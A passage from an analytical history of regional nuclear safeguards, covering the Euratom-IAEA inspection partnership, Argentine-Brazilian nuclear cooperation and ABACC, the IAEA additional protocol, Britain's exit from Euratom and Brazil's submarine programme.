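The partnership explains only part of the drop. Thorstensen and Chitumbo say that the closure of two large facilities also contributed, but they don't say how much. The three fuel plants in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved, and 320 of those days were saved at a plant that was not fully operating. The IAEA has also given a smaller figure, a cut of nearly 25 percent in the number of its inspections. The two figures are compatible because an inspection that once took four inspectors a week still counts as one if a single inspector now does it in two days.

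It is also unclear how much of the saving came from sharing work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute it mainly to the end of observation and joint teams and to planning only the inspections that the IAEA's own criteria required. The IAEA had been exceeding those criteria, and it could have stopped doing so at small plants without Euratom's help. Euratom took a similar view in 1997, five years after the signing. It said that the old approach had wasted the IAEA's resources, and that joint teams had often followed "one job, one person" informally before the deal made it a rule. If so, the formal rule cannot explain much of the drop at plants where teams already worked that way. The partnership probably contributed more by giving both bodies a reason to ask which visits they needed.

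### Who gained and who complained

The IAEA benefited most clearly. It moved inspectors to other work, including safeguards in the new states of the former Soviet Union, and began testing some of the partnership's procedures for use in other countries.

Plant operators were supposed to have fewer inspectors on site and fewer conflicting demands from the two inspectorates. In return, they had to send precise information about production and shipments in advance. The benefit to operators is harder to confirm, because the published figures count only the IAEA's inspection days and not Euratom's. If Euratom continued to send as many inspectors as before, disruption at the factory would have fallen to about half its earlier level, not a seventh.

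Britain supported the deal, although the 1973 agreement did not cover Britain. In November 1993, a minister answering a question in Parliament said that the government attached particular importance to dividing inspection work sensibly between the IAEA and Euratom (Hansard, 1993). The minister added that talks on the partnership were still going on, a year and a half after the signing.

Complaints about special treatment for Euratom predated the partnership. According to the IAEA, when governments negotiated the safeguards system for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, some industrial states that belonged to no regional group wanted the same treatment as Euratom's members. Lighter inspections for Europe could easily have revived that grievance. Thorstensen and Chitumbo partly answer it by saying that the IAEA could extend elements of the approach to other places with the necessary technical capabilities.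 The IAEA likewise suggested sharing equipment and laboratories with national systems of nuclear accounting. But few countries had laboratories like Euratom's or its more than 30 years of experience, so an offer open to all countries would in practice still favour the richest.

The Europeans have since raised objections too. Mildenstein, who works for the Commission, warns that attempts to apply "one job, one person" without Euratom's involvement are legally doubtful, because the 1973 agreement is based on cooperation between Euratom and the IAEA. If one inspector is enough, the IAEA can ask why that inspector should come from Euratom. The two organisations were still discussing the division of work in June 2011, when they set up a group to review it, according to *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards*.

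### Whether the IAEA can trust shared instruments

The more serious objection is that the IAEA now depends on equipment and staff from the body it is supposed to check. If a member government persuaded a Euratom official to help hide the removal of spent fuel, the official could visit the reactor alone and handle the camera under the partnership, whereas an IAEA inspector might have been present under the earlier observation arrangement.

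The IAEA's main answer is authentication, which means making sure a recording or measurement is genuine and comes from the right place. If the official opened the camera to change the recording, the unit would show signs of tampering. If the official set it up in front of another pool, the location device would reveal this. IAEA staff would also see the pictures in Luxembourg, so a blocked lens would be hard to explain. This is a good defence, and in some ways better than a human observer, who gets tired and goes home at night. But it was not complete in 1995, when, according to Thorstensen and Chitumbo, engineers were still working on a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems.

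Authentication protects a camera much better than a figure that someone writes down. If a lone Euratom inspector weighs a drum and records 100 kg when the scale shows 95, a seal on the scale will not reveal the false entry, so someone has to weigh the drum again. The partnership relied on "quality control measures" for this, but Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not describe them, so an outsider cannot judge how strong they were.

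Checking a random selection would deal with much of this problem at a modest cost. Suppose a store holds 200 drums, and the records for 10 of them are false. If the IAEA picks 30 drums at random and weighs them again, the chance that it misses all 10 is

(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19.

So the IAEA has an 81 percent chance of finding at least one false record after repeating 15 percent of the work. This works only if the IAEA selects the sample itself after the other inspector has finished, and if nobody can move or correct the drums in the meantime. If there were only one false record, the chance of finding it would be 15 percent.

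Random rechecks were not a new idea to the two inspectorates. The Commission's 1979 plans for a research reactor with 1,700 kg of plutonium gave each body 100 inspector-days for radiation measurements made at random. But Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not list random rechecks among the elements of the partnership. ABACC's side complained that the IAEA ignored proposals to audit regional findings statistically, which suggests that random rechecks did not become a general method for deciding how far to trust a regional body.

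The IAEA can also take its own samples, but the partnership arguably weakened its position by having the two inspectorates share laboratories. Under the joint-team rules, each could have its own laboratory analyse the material. Sharing saves money, but an honest mistake in a shared laboratory, such as a badly calibrated instrument, gives both inspectorates the same wrong answer, and they cannot detect it by comparing results. The IAEA could test the laboratory with material of known composition or have some samples analysed twice. The 1973 agreement still allows it to take duplicate samples, though each one restores a little of the work that the partnership removed.

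## Argentina and Brazil agree to inspect each other, 1980 to 1994

In 1980 Argentina and Brazil were both developing uranium enrichment without international safeguards. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few percent for power-station fuel or much higher for a bomb. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both regarded as a way for the nuclear powers to hold back other countries' industries. By 1994 inspectors from each country were visiting the other's plants, and the IAEA had the right to check all the nuclear material in both countries.

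### Cooperation under military rule

Argentina and Brazil's worst quarrel of the 1970s was over water. In 1973 Brazil pressed ahead with the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, a few miles from the Argentine border, and the dispute reached the United Nations. The two military governments settled it in 1979. In May 1980 a Brazilian president visited Argentina for the first time in more than forty years, and the governments signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement. It covered radioisotopes, nuclear safety and the recycling of fuel, among other subjects (Marzo 2004, *Regional Arrangements*), but did not provide for inspections.

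Paul Findley, a Republican US congressman, proposed mutual inspections on a trip to Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977. He argued that Argentina and Brazil could calm suspicions in Washington and elsewhere by inspecting each other, without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan immediately, but the Argentines were interested and spent years trying to persuade Brazil. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) highlights Findley's trip and includes the transcript of a 2012 conference at which former officials from both countries discussed newly released documents.

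Argentina was also the first to share a secret, telling the Brazilian government that it could enrich uranium before announcing this publicly in 1983. Brazil's programme was harder to open up because the army, navy and air force each had separate laboratories and budgets. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) attributes this division to competition for scarce money rather than a grand plan. The navy, which wanted reactors for submarines and argued against building weapons, prevailed.

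### The presidents visit the enrichment plants

Argentina's military government collapsed after it lost the Falklands War of 1982, and Raúl Alfonsín, an elected civilian, took office in late 1983. In 1985, José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades. That November the two met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, and declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful.

In July 1987 Sarney toured the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in southern Argentina, which had never been open to the public. That year he also wrote personally to Alfonsín to say that Brazil could enrich uranium too. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant at Iperó, near São Paulo, in April 1988, and the governments set up a permanent committee on nuclear cooperation. In November Sarney returned to Argentina to see the nuclear centre at Ezeiza.

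These visits ended some of the secrecy and showed the armed forces, some of whose officers had objected, that civilians were now in charge. But they were not inspections, because a president who walks past a row of centrifuges can't tell how much uranium they have enriched or where it went.

The itinerary did not include Cachimbo, a site in the Brazilian Amazon. In late 1986 and early 1987, reports came out about shafts there that the military had apparently prepared for nuclear tests. The Brazilian government denied this until 1990. Spektor writes that Argentina knew about the site, although Brazil never officially informed it, and decided to continue the talks.

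The next presidents, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil, turned the declarations into binding rules. Both had promised to bring down inflation and wanted foreign investment, which suspicion about their countries' nuclear programmes discouraged. On 28 November 1990, again at Foz do Iguaçu, they announced a common system for nuclear accounting. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the declaration also began reciprocal inspections and opened negotiations with the IAEA. It committed both countries to work towards bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America, fully into force.

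Argentina and Brazil signed the bilateral agreement at Guadalajara in Mexico on 18 July 1991. Each country promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to place all of it under the common system. They also gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for work such as digging canals, as long as nobody can technically distinguish the devices from bombs. Both had insisted on their right to these explosions. The agreement created ABACC, with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, to run the system.

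### The common accounting system

The system uses the same kind of material balance as the European fuel factory. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues explain in *30 years of ABACC* that it is based on two documents. An annex to the bilateral agreement contains the basic rules, which the countries can change only by amending the agreement. A longer set of general procedures contains the details, which ABACC's governing body can update. ABACC also negotiates an application manual for each plant with the country concerned. The manual sets how often inspectors come and what they check.

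Suppose the 100 kg drum of uranium powder travels from an Argentine plant to a Brazilian fuel factory. The plant must notify its national authority of any international transfer 30 days ahead. If the shipment exceeds one effective kilogram, the authority must then warn ABACC at least 20 days ahead. One effective kilogram equals 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent, so a single drum needs no warning. ABACC learns about it from Argentina's monthly report of inventory changes, due 20 days after the end of the month. If the drum leaves on 1 March, ABACC may not hear of it until 20 April.

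Plants in the EU report directly to the Commission, but Argentine and Brazilian plants report to their own governments, which report to ABACC. A government could therefore alter the figures before passing them on. ABACC guards against this mainly by sending inspectors from the other country to check the plants.

### Inspectors on loan

The bilateral agreement divides control of ABACC equally. Each government appoints two of the four members of the Commission, which governs ABACC. A Secretariat does the daily work, with one secretary from each country. Marzo put the annual budget at $3 million in 2004, half from each government. The real cost is higher, because the governments also pay the inspectors' salaries and equipment purchases are arranged separately.

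The inspectors don't work for ABACC permanently. Each government proposes candidates, mostly from its safeguards authority or other official nuclear bodies, and the ABACC Commission draws up a list of those who qualify. The Secretariat calls them in when it needs them, and the agreement says it should send them to the other country's plants. So a Brazilian checks the drum if an inspection falls before it leaves Argentina, and an Argentine checks it in Brazil. The host country's national inspectors may come along.

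In 2004 ABACC could draw on about 30 inspectors from each country, with an average of 15 years' relevant experience. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at about 50 from each. The Secretariat prefers inspectors who normally work at the same type of plant as the one they inspect. A reactor engineer is likely to notice an odd entry in a reactor's logbook that a full-time auditor would miss.

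Before a mission, the inspectors meet in Rio, where the Secretariat briefs them on any open questions and hands out seals, sampling flasks and working papers. At the plant they make the same kinds of checks as IAEA inspectors. They must record firm conclusions before they return to their regular jobs, because they may not be available later to explain their notes. In 2003 ABACC was responsible for 76 plants and smaller locations, and it made 108 inspections using 400 inspector-days.

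Cross-inspection makes it hard for one country to cheat while its own officials ignore it, because an Argentine inspector has good reason to report missing Brazilian plutonium. Like Euratom's system, it does less to reassure outsiders who suspect collusion, and inspectors might be lenient with their hosts in the hope of the same treatment at home. It also makes it less clear whom the inspectors serve. ABACC's staff have international status, but Marzo considers it an advantage that inspectors feel responsible for acting "in the name of their country".

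### What happens when the figures do not match

If the Argentine inspector finds 95 kg in the drum and the Brazilian ledger shows 100 kg, the procedure is as follows:

1. The inspector reports the discrepancy and recommends what to do about it.
2. The Secretariat follows it up immediately, and compares the results with those from related plants. How urgent it is depends on the type and amount of material and on the importance of the plant.
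3. If nobody can explain the gap, it may count as an anomaly, and the Secretariat reports it to the ABACC Commission.
4. The ABACC Commission informs Brazil, which must correct the problem.
5. If Brazil has broken the agreement, the ABACC Commission informs both governments. In a serious case, Argentina may suspend or end the agreement, after notifying the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

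ABACC cannot punish a company or put its managers under supervision, as Euratom did at Lingen. Neither country can outvote the other, because each has two members. If Brazil's two members insisted the scale was faulty, the dispute would go back to the governments. Argentina would at least know about it, because its own inspector had found the gap.

The final remedy is to end the agreement, but that would also end Argentina's right to inspect Brazilian plants just when it would most want to know what was in them.

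### The Quadripartite Agreement

The bilateral agreement took effect on 12 December 1991. The next day, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna. It covers all nuclear material in both countries (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991, unofficial copy). As under the 1973 agreement with Euratom, the IAEA makes its own measurements but takes "due account" of how effective the regional system is. The IAEA accepted this arrangement before ABACC had inspected anything.

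ABACC's Secretariat began work in July 1992, and that September the two governments gave it their first full lists of nuclear material. The Quadripartite Agreement entered into force on 4 March 1994, after both parliaments had approved it. For more than a year before that, ABACC was the only inspectorate that covered all nuclear material in both countries, because the IAEA had access only to plants under older, narrower agreements. ABACC's inspections peaked in 1994, when it had to verify the initial inventory for the new agreement.

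A protocol requires ABACC and the IAEA to reach independent conclusions, while working jointly wherever feasible, using compatible criteria and avoiding unnecessary duplication. Their inspectors meet in Rio before a mission to divide the tasks. They take samples together from the same randomly chosen items, then write separate reports. ABACC also sends the IAEA its reports on all its inspections under the agreement. The two bodies had agreed on 19 sets of common procedures for using equipment by 2004, and on about 40 by ABACC's thirtieth anniversary.

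The protocol also entitles ABACC to treatment no less favourable than the IAEA gives to regional systems of comparable independence and effectiveness. Euratom was the only other such system, so ABACC could ask for whatever Euratom got if it could show that it was as independent and effective. A liaison committee is supposed to review the arrangements at least once a year. It has met much less often, and its tenth meeting took place in December 2008, according to NTI, an American security organisation.

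Both countries had developed enrichment technology themselves because others would not sell it to them, and they didn't want inspectors to take the designs. The agreement therefore requires the IAEA to protect technological secrets and to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a country considers a plant's design especially sensitive, IAEA staff can examine the documents on that country's premises or at ABACC, without taking a copy to Vienna. The documents must stay available for the IAEA to examine again. ABACC's own procedures have a similar rule, so that a Brazilian engineer cannot take home the plans of an Argentine plant.

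Brazil's submarine project received special treatment. A country may use nuclear material to power a submarine under separate procedures, which it must arrange with the IAEA and which apply only while the material is in use for propulsion. The IAEA learns the total amount and composition of the material, but the arrangement may not involve classified knowledge of the vessel.

The IAEA's Board can also take a case to the UN Security Council, which gives the system an outside authority that ABACC lacks. But the Quadripartite Agreement lasts only as long as both countries belong to the bilateral one. If Argentina ended the bilateral agreement because Brazil had cheated, the IAEA would also lose its rights under the Quadripartite Agreement and have to rely on the older agreements for particular plants. This gap was serious in 1994 but became less so when Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation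 Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, because that treaty separately obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards.

### Whether the inspections created trust

ABACC's supporters often recommend it to other rival states. Marzo's 2004 paper was for a workshop in Dubai on a Gulf free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2015 a Brazilian ambassador suggested ABACC as a model for the Middle East. The advice is most useful if inspections turned Argentina and Brazil into partners. If the partnership came first, countries that still fear each other may be unable to copy ABACC.

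The dates suggest that much of the confidence between Argentina and Brazil came before ABACC. By the time the agency began work in 1992, the two countries had settled the river dispute, cooperated on nuclear research for 12 years and shown each other their enrichment plants. Spektor reports that by 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy. Even ABACC's own staff, in the anniversary paper by Marzo and colleagues, call the agency the result of confidence building.

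Historians disagree about how much Argentina and Brazil feared each other. Spektor describes two schools. One, which includes João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, holds that each country wanted nuclear technology as insurance against the other, and that Argentina, weakened by war and economic crisis, sought an agreement to restrain a stronger Brazil. The other accepts that the armed forces were suspicious of each other but argues that neither country felt an urgent threat. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) reaches the strongest conclusion, that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one.

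Spektor's evidence mostly supports the second school. The two countries' nuclear scientists knew one another from training together in Europe and the United States. Some senior Brazilian officials thought that Argentina might one day build a nuclear explosive, but the documents show no urgency about it. The best evidence is that Argentina continued as before after learning about what looked like a test site at Cachimbo, which a government that seriously feared a Brazilian bomb would hardly have done.

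Documents on Brazil's secret programme are scarce, so historians depend heavily on interviews. Mallea and colleagues warn that the former officials made cooperation sound smoother than the records show. The officials had a motive to do so, because a success story helps both countries argue against more intrusive international rules. In the late 1970s, both countries' intelligence services had warned that a dangerous competition was possible.

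The generals settled the river dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, so cooperation did not depend on democracy. But the visits to secret plants came only under the civilian presidents Alfonsín and Sarney, who each had domestic reasons to bring the military's projects into the open.

Outside pressure probably mattered more at the beginning. In 1977 President Carter persuaded West Germany not to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology. A 1978 law then blocked American nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Spektor argues that Brazil came to see cooperation with Argentina as protection against such pressure. This would explain why governments that did not greatly fear each other still wanted mutual inspections, partly to satisfy Washington. The argument is less convincing for 1991, when both countries accepted the IAEA safeguards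 that their cooperation was supposed to help them avoid. Menem's and Collor's economic plans explain that decision better.

ABACC made the openness routine. The visits of 1987 and 1988 depended on two presidents who got along, and covered only the places they chose to show. From 1992 each country had the right to send inspectors to all of the other's declared nuclear material, whoever was in power. ABACC also gave both governments practice in accepting foreign inspectors before the IAEA arrived with broader powers.

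Spektor concludes that the arrangements have managed mistrust between the two countries without ending it, and cites a 2009 American embassy cable about Argentine officials' worries. The officials thought Brazil was unlikely to leave ABACC or develop a nuclear weapon. If it did, they said, Argentina would demonstrate its abilities through an advanced peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

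## Stricter IAEA rules test both regional systems, 1994 to 2026

When the Quadripartite Agreement took effect in March 1994, the IAEA was already working on stricter rules. The agreement let IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material that Argentina and Brazil declared, as the 1973 agreement did in Europe. But Iraq had accepted the same kind of inspections and run a secret weapons programme anyway, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

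### Iraq and the additional protocol

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and estimates before the 1991 Gulf War put it at least four or five years away from having enough material for a bomb. Hirsch (2004) recounts that inspectors then found a programme far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. According to The Washington Institute, the IAEA found nuclear activities at 30 Iraqi sites, but Iraq had declared nuclear material at only one, al-Tuwaitha.

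Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, blame the rules more than the inspectors. Iraq's agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points in declared plants, with no right to enter even a neighbouring building, and gave them little information about the rest of the country.

The IAEA closed some of the gaps under its existing powers. In 1992, for example, it changed when and how governments had to report the design of new plants. For the rest it needed new legal authority. A committee of member states negotiated from July 1996 to April 1997, and in May the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A government that accepts the protocol has to do the following:

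- It declares much more than nuclear material, including fuel-cycle research, factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts, exports of such equipment, and every building on a nuclear site.
- It lets inspectors go anywhere on such a site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also ask to visit other places if they have a question or find an inconsistency.
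- It lets them take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, away from declared plants. A few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium nearby.

Governments that wanted to spare their industries limited what the protocol requires. States report exports of nuclear equipment but not imports, the IAEA does not check the reports systematically, and the lists leave out equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses. Rosenthal and colleagues count Argentina and Brazil's steps towards creating ABACC among the outside events that helped the talks succeed, but neither country has accepted the protocol.

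### What regional bookkeeping cannot find

A regional inspectorate is good at comparing records. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018) describes how Euratom automatically matched every declared shipment between two accounting areas with a declared receipt. This check would flag the drum of uranium powder if it never arrived. But comparing records can't reveal a secret plant, because its operator files no reports.

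Inspectors have to find such a plant from other clues, such as satellite pictures or a foreign company's sale of special pumps. Many of these clues come from outside the region, where a global body is better placed to collect them. In March 2024, for example, public reports said that France would continue to help Brazil with its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine. The IAEA's *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024) says the agency wrote to France on 2 May to ask for any relevant information under France's additional protocol. France answered on 15 October that it had worked with Brazil on the submarines' conventional components since 2008, and that it would keep declaring whatever the protocol required. ABACC could not have demanded an answer, because France has no duty to declare anything to it.

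If a factory loses a drum, its government and the regional body both want to find it. But a hidden weapons programme usually belongs to the government itself, and the regional body depends on that government for money, staff or information. Euratom is less dependent on governments than ABACC, because its inspectors work for the Commission and plants send it their accounts directly. But it too relied on national police and security services when the Plumbat uranium disappeared.

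### Europe divides the new tasks

The EU countries signed their protocols in September 1998. These took effect together on 30 April 2004, the day before ten more countries joined the Union. France and Britain had separate versions with the same starting date.

The Commission and national governments split the declarations, because the Euratom Treaty gives the Commission authority over nuclear material and much of the protocol concerns activities that involve none. The Commission reports on uranium mines and stocks of ore concentrate, among other things. The governments report on research, equipment manufacturing and exports, and long-term plans. Both contribute to the descriptions of nuclear sites. A government may hand its share to the Commission, and several have. At an enrichment plant, the Commission accounts for the uranium, while the government declares the factory that made the centrifuges.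 The IAEA gets both sets of information and can ask whether a country is making more centrifuges than its declared plants need.

The division of work during visits varies even more. Calvez, Bon Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Safeguards Inspection Regimes in Euratom Member States*, surveyed authorities in 13 countries, ten of them in Euratom. Five of the ten have their own safeguards inspectors: Finland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Sweden. The others mostly provide a contact point between the plants and the international inspectors. Three of the answers show how different the results can be:

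| | Own safeguards inspectors | Euratom at visits under the protocol | After unannounced inspections began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | No | Always | Fewer inspections at first, more in 2019 |
| Finland | Yes | Sometimes | Fewer joint inspections |
| France | No | Never | About 60 percent more inspection work at power reactors |

Calvez and colleagues found no logical pattern in how the inspectorates used unannounced and short-notice inspections, or in how these inspections affected the workload. In France, part of the explanation is that Euratom alone carries out the unannounced inspections at power reactors.

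In the surveyed EU countries without nuclear weapons, Euratom and the IAEA do most inspections together, and the IAEA rarely inspects alone. In France, which has the EU's largest nuclear industry, Euratom does about 300 inspections a year alone, and the IAEA takes part in only about 20 others. This is because France, as a nuclear-weapon state, has a separate agreement that limits the IAEA but not Euratom.

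In some countries without national inspectors, Euratom also represents the state in dealings with the IAEA. It does this during joint inspections, where it is also supposed to reach independent conclusions. This saves small countries from hiring inspectors they would seldom need. But it puts Euratom in an awkward position during a search for undeclared activities, because the state it represents may be hiding them.

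### New accounting rules for Euratom

Meanwhile, a 2022 evaluation of Euratom's own accounting rules, set out in the 2005 safeguards regulation, concluded that they had worked but were gradually becoming less effective as technology and the nuclear sector changed. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023. The Council approved it in February 2025, and it took effect on 6 July 2025.

The European Commission says that the new regulation reduces the burden on users of small amounts of nuclear material. This matters for many sites, since more than 850 of the about 1,200 locations under safeguards that Calvez and colleagues counted in their 13 countries were outside nuclear facilities proper. For certain complex plants, the regulation requires operators to consider safeguards at the design stage, when leaving room for a camera is still cheap. It also adds reporting templates for deep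 waste repositories and new types of reactors, and more requirements for electronic reporting.

All these changes improve the accounts of declared material. None of those the Commission lists concerns the search for secret plants.

### Britain leaves

Britain's exit from Euratom shows how much a country can depend on a regional inspectorate. Euratom had kept the central accounts for Britain's civil nuclear material since 1973, and its inspectors had done most of the safeguards work there. Under the draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018, Britain had to set up a system with "equivalent effectiveness and coverage".

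Sudakovova (2019), in *BREXATOM*, describes what this involved. Britain needed new software to track nuclear material and planned to run it alongside Euratom's by the end of 2018. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had to recruit and train more safeguards inspectors. Britain would take over the Commission's safeguards equipment in British plants and reimburse the EU for it. It also had to negotiate a new agreement with the IAEA and nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries, without which trade in fuel and parts might have stopped. Britain originally planned to switch systems in March 2019, but a transition period postponed the switch to the end of 2020.

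The nuclear industry had not asked to leave Euratom. Sudakovova cites EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, as seeing no particular benefits in leaving. A House of Commons committee thought Britain would gain some flexibility, for example by no longer having to follow Euratom's rules on reviewing investments in new plants. The lawyer Silke Goldberg, whom Sudakovova also cites, considered the decision political and thought the government was reluctant to accept the jurisdiction of a foreign institution. If Goldberg is right, the court-backed powers that make Euratom stronger than the IAEA also contributed to Britain's departure.

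Britain built a working national system, but it needed several years' notice, an experienced regulator and help from both Euratom and the IAEA. Britain also lost the automatic matching of shipment and receipt records. If a drum of nuclear material now travels from a British plant to a French one, the British regulator holds the shipment record and Euratom holds the receipt record.

### The screens at Resende

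The main dispute between ABACC's members and the IAEA was over what inspectors could see. Brazil was about to start a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges its navy had developed. In early 2004, IAEA inspectors found the centrifuges behind screens. The government said a full view would reveal trade secrets.

Brazil's effort to hide its centrifuges came at a bad time. Iran's secret enrichment plant had come to light in 2002, and in February 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to selling centrifuge technology abroad. If Brazil were allowed to hide its centrifuges, Iran might demand the same treatment. Some outsiders also suspected that Brazil wanted to conceal where parts of its design came from.

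Inspectors can do much of their work at a centrifuge enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge. Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and produces 111 kg enriched to 4 percent and 889 kg depleted to 0.3 percent. The account balances because the 7.1 kg of uranium-235 in the natural uranium equals the 4.4 kg in the enriched uranium plus the 2.7 kg in the depleted uranium. But it would still balance if the staff secretly fed in another 1,000 kg and drew off the product through a hidden pipe, so inspectors need to see the pipes to rule this out.

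By the end of November 2004, Brazil and the IAEA had agreed that the centrifuges would stay behind screens, while inspectors would get a better view of the pipes and valves around them. Brazil started the plant in 2006. The agreement was sensible for a declared plant, where what matters is where the uranium goes. But the IAEA could not use it to learn whether Brazil had more centrifuges elsewhere. An additional protocol would have helped with that.

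ABACC was not much use as a go-between in this dispute. A regional inspectorate could in principle look behind the screens for the IAEA and keep the design secret, but ABACC would send Argentine inspectors. Argentina has its own enrichment technology, so Brazil had as much reason to hide the machines from its inspectors as from the IAEA's.

### Why Argentina and Brazil refuse the protocol

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, only six Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons had more than one nuclear facility and no additional protocol in place in March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, updated in early 2026, still show no protocol for Brazil, and its list for Argentina has none either.

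Brazil's main argument is fairness. The treaty also obliges the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, and many South American governments cite those powers' slow progress as a reason not to take on more duties (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Brazil's 2008 defence strategy made this position official policy. Brazil also has secrets to protect, as it showed at Resende, although the protocol lets governments shield sensitive technology during visits.

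Costa, who studied the two countries' nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008, finds that in the 2000s Argentina wanted access to foreign markets, while Brazil pursued technological independence and international status. An exporter has more to gain from a favourable IAEA finding, so one might expect Argentina to sign an additional protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear disarmament policies, urges it to do so. But signing without Brazil would weaken a common system that rests on equal treatment.

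### The suppliers' compromise of 2011

The refusal could have restricted Argentina's and Brazil's access to enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries agree on common rules for nuclear trade, spent years discussing stricter conditions for selling this technology. Many members wanted to sell only to countries with an additional protocol. But the group decides by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil are both members, so either could block that condition.

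In June 2011 the group agreed on a compromise. A buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol or, "pending this", apply appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional nuclear accounting system approved by the IAEA's Board. The text names no country, but the exception was written for the Quadripartite Agreement.

ABACC presented the decision as recognition that the Quadripartite Agreement is an alternative to the protocol. This is true for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the phrase "pending this" describes the regional system as a stopgap. The two countries that benefited were also among those whose consent was required. The group made no technical finding that ABACC could detect what the protocol is meant to detect.

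### Equivalent guarantee or shelter?

In a 2015 statement published by the United Nations, Brazil told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that all its nuclear material was "doubly verified", by ABACC and by the IAEA. Supporters of ABACC add that its inspectors come from the neighbouring country, which has good reason to be careful. They argue that Brazil and Argentina already give the world at least as much assurance as an Additional Protocol with the IAEA would.

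Double checking is valuable for declared material. Suppose each inspectorate has an 80 percent chance of spotting a false entry in a plant's books. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. In practice, ABACC and the IAEA often take samples from the same items, so the gain is smaller. Two inspectorates that start from the books will also both miss a secret plant that isn't recorded in them.

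A neighbour might still hear about a secret plant through its own scientists and spies. Argentina knew about the shafts at Cachimbo in the 1980s but kept quiet and continued the talks. That was before ABACC existed, and Argentina would now have a treaty to invoke. Even so, the case suggests that a neighbour may put the relationship ahead of informing other countries, which is what outsiders fear about regional inspection.

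The 2011 decision is good evidence for the opposing view that ABACC shelters its members from stricter inspection, since a country without a regional system would not have qualified for the exception. ABACC made refusal easier by giving both countries a respectable alternative to point to, but it did not cause the refusal. Four of the six holdouts in 2009 had no regional inspectorate, and Brazil would have the same complaint about disarmament without one.

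The IAEA draws its broader conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. Argentina and Brazil have no additional protocol, so they cannot get that conclusion, however well ABACC does its work. In June 2026 the European Union told the IAEA's Board that the agreement and protocol together were the "current verification standard".

Some experts want ABACC to close the gap itself. Luers's *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* reports a proposal that ABACC also verify the absence of undeclared activities and take over some of the IAEA's duties. ABACC already has experience with environmental sampling and remote monitoring. But Argentina and Brazil would have to give it wider access than they have been willing to give the IAEA, and ABACC would still lack the IAEA's information from the rest of the world. Outsiders would also have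 to believe that either country would expose the other's undeclared activities.

### Brazil's nuclear submarine

Brazil's submarine may give the IAEA a better opportunity to ask for more. Under Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, Brazil must first arrange special procedures for the submarine's fuel with the IAEA, and no state has ever completed such an arrangement. When WorldECR (2022) reported on the talks, the five nuclear-weapon states were the only members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with nuclear submarines, and Australia was negotiating over its own plans.

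Nuclear submarines are difficult to inspect. At a power reactor, sealed cameras record the fuel between inspections, but a submarine can stay at sea for long periods, and a navy will not let foreigners put cameras next to its reactor. Inspectors can measure the fuel before it goes in and after it comes out, which may be years later, but they also need some assurance about the time in between.

Brazil informed the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks, and submitted a proposal on 25 May 2022. That autumn IAEA staff visited the plants involved and suggested a set of checks. By November 2024, according to the agency's report, the talks had produced some practical results:

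- Brazil had explained which information it considered classified, and the IAEA had proposed technical ways to protect the design of the fuel.
- In September 2024 Brazil sent updated design information on the prototype reactor it was building on land.
- The same month, inspectors tested a procedure for checking the prototype's construction without seeing its sensitive parts.

ABACC took part in the talks and passed Brazil's information on to the IAEA. Brazil says that both bodies will apply safeguards to all the plants that make the submarine's fuel. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Brazil called the programme "fully indigenous and autonomous", a description that excludes the conventional parts on which France has helped.

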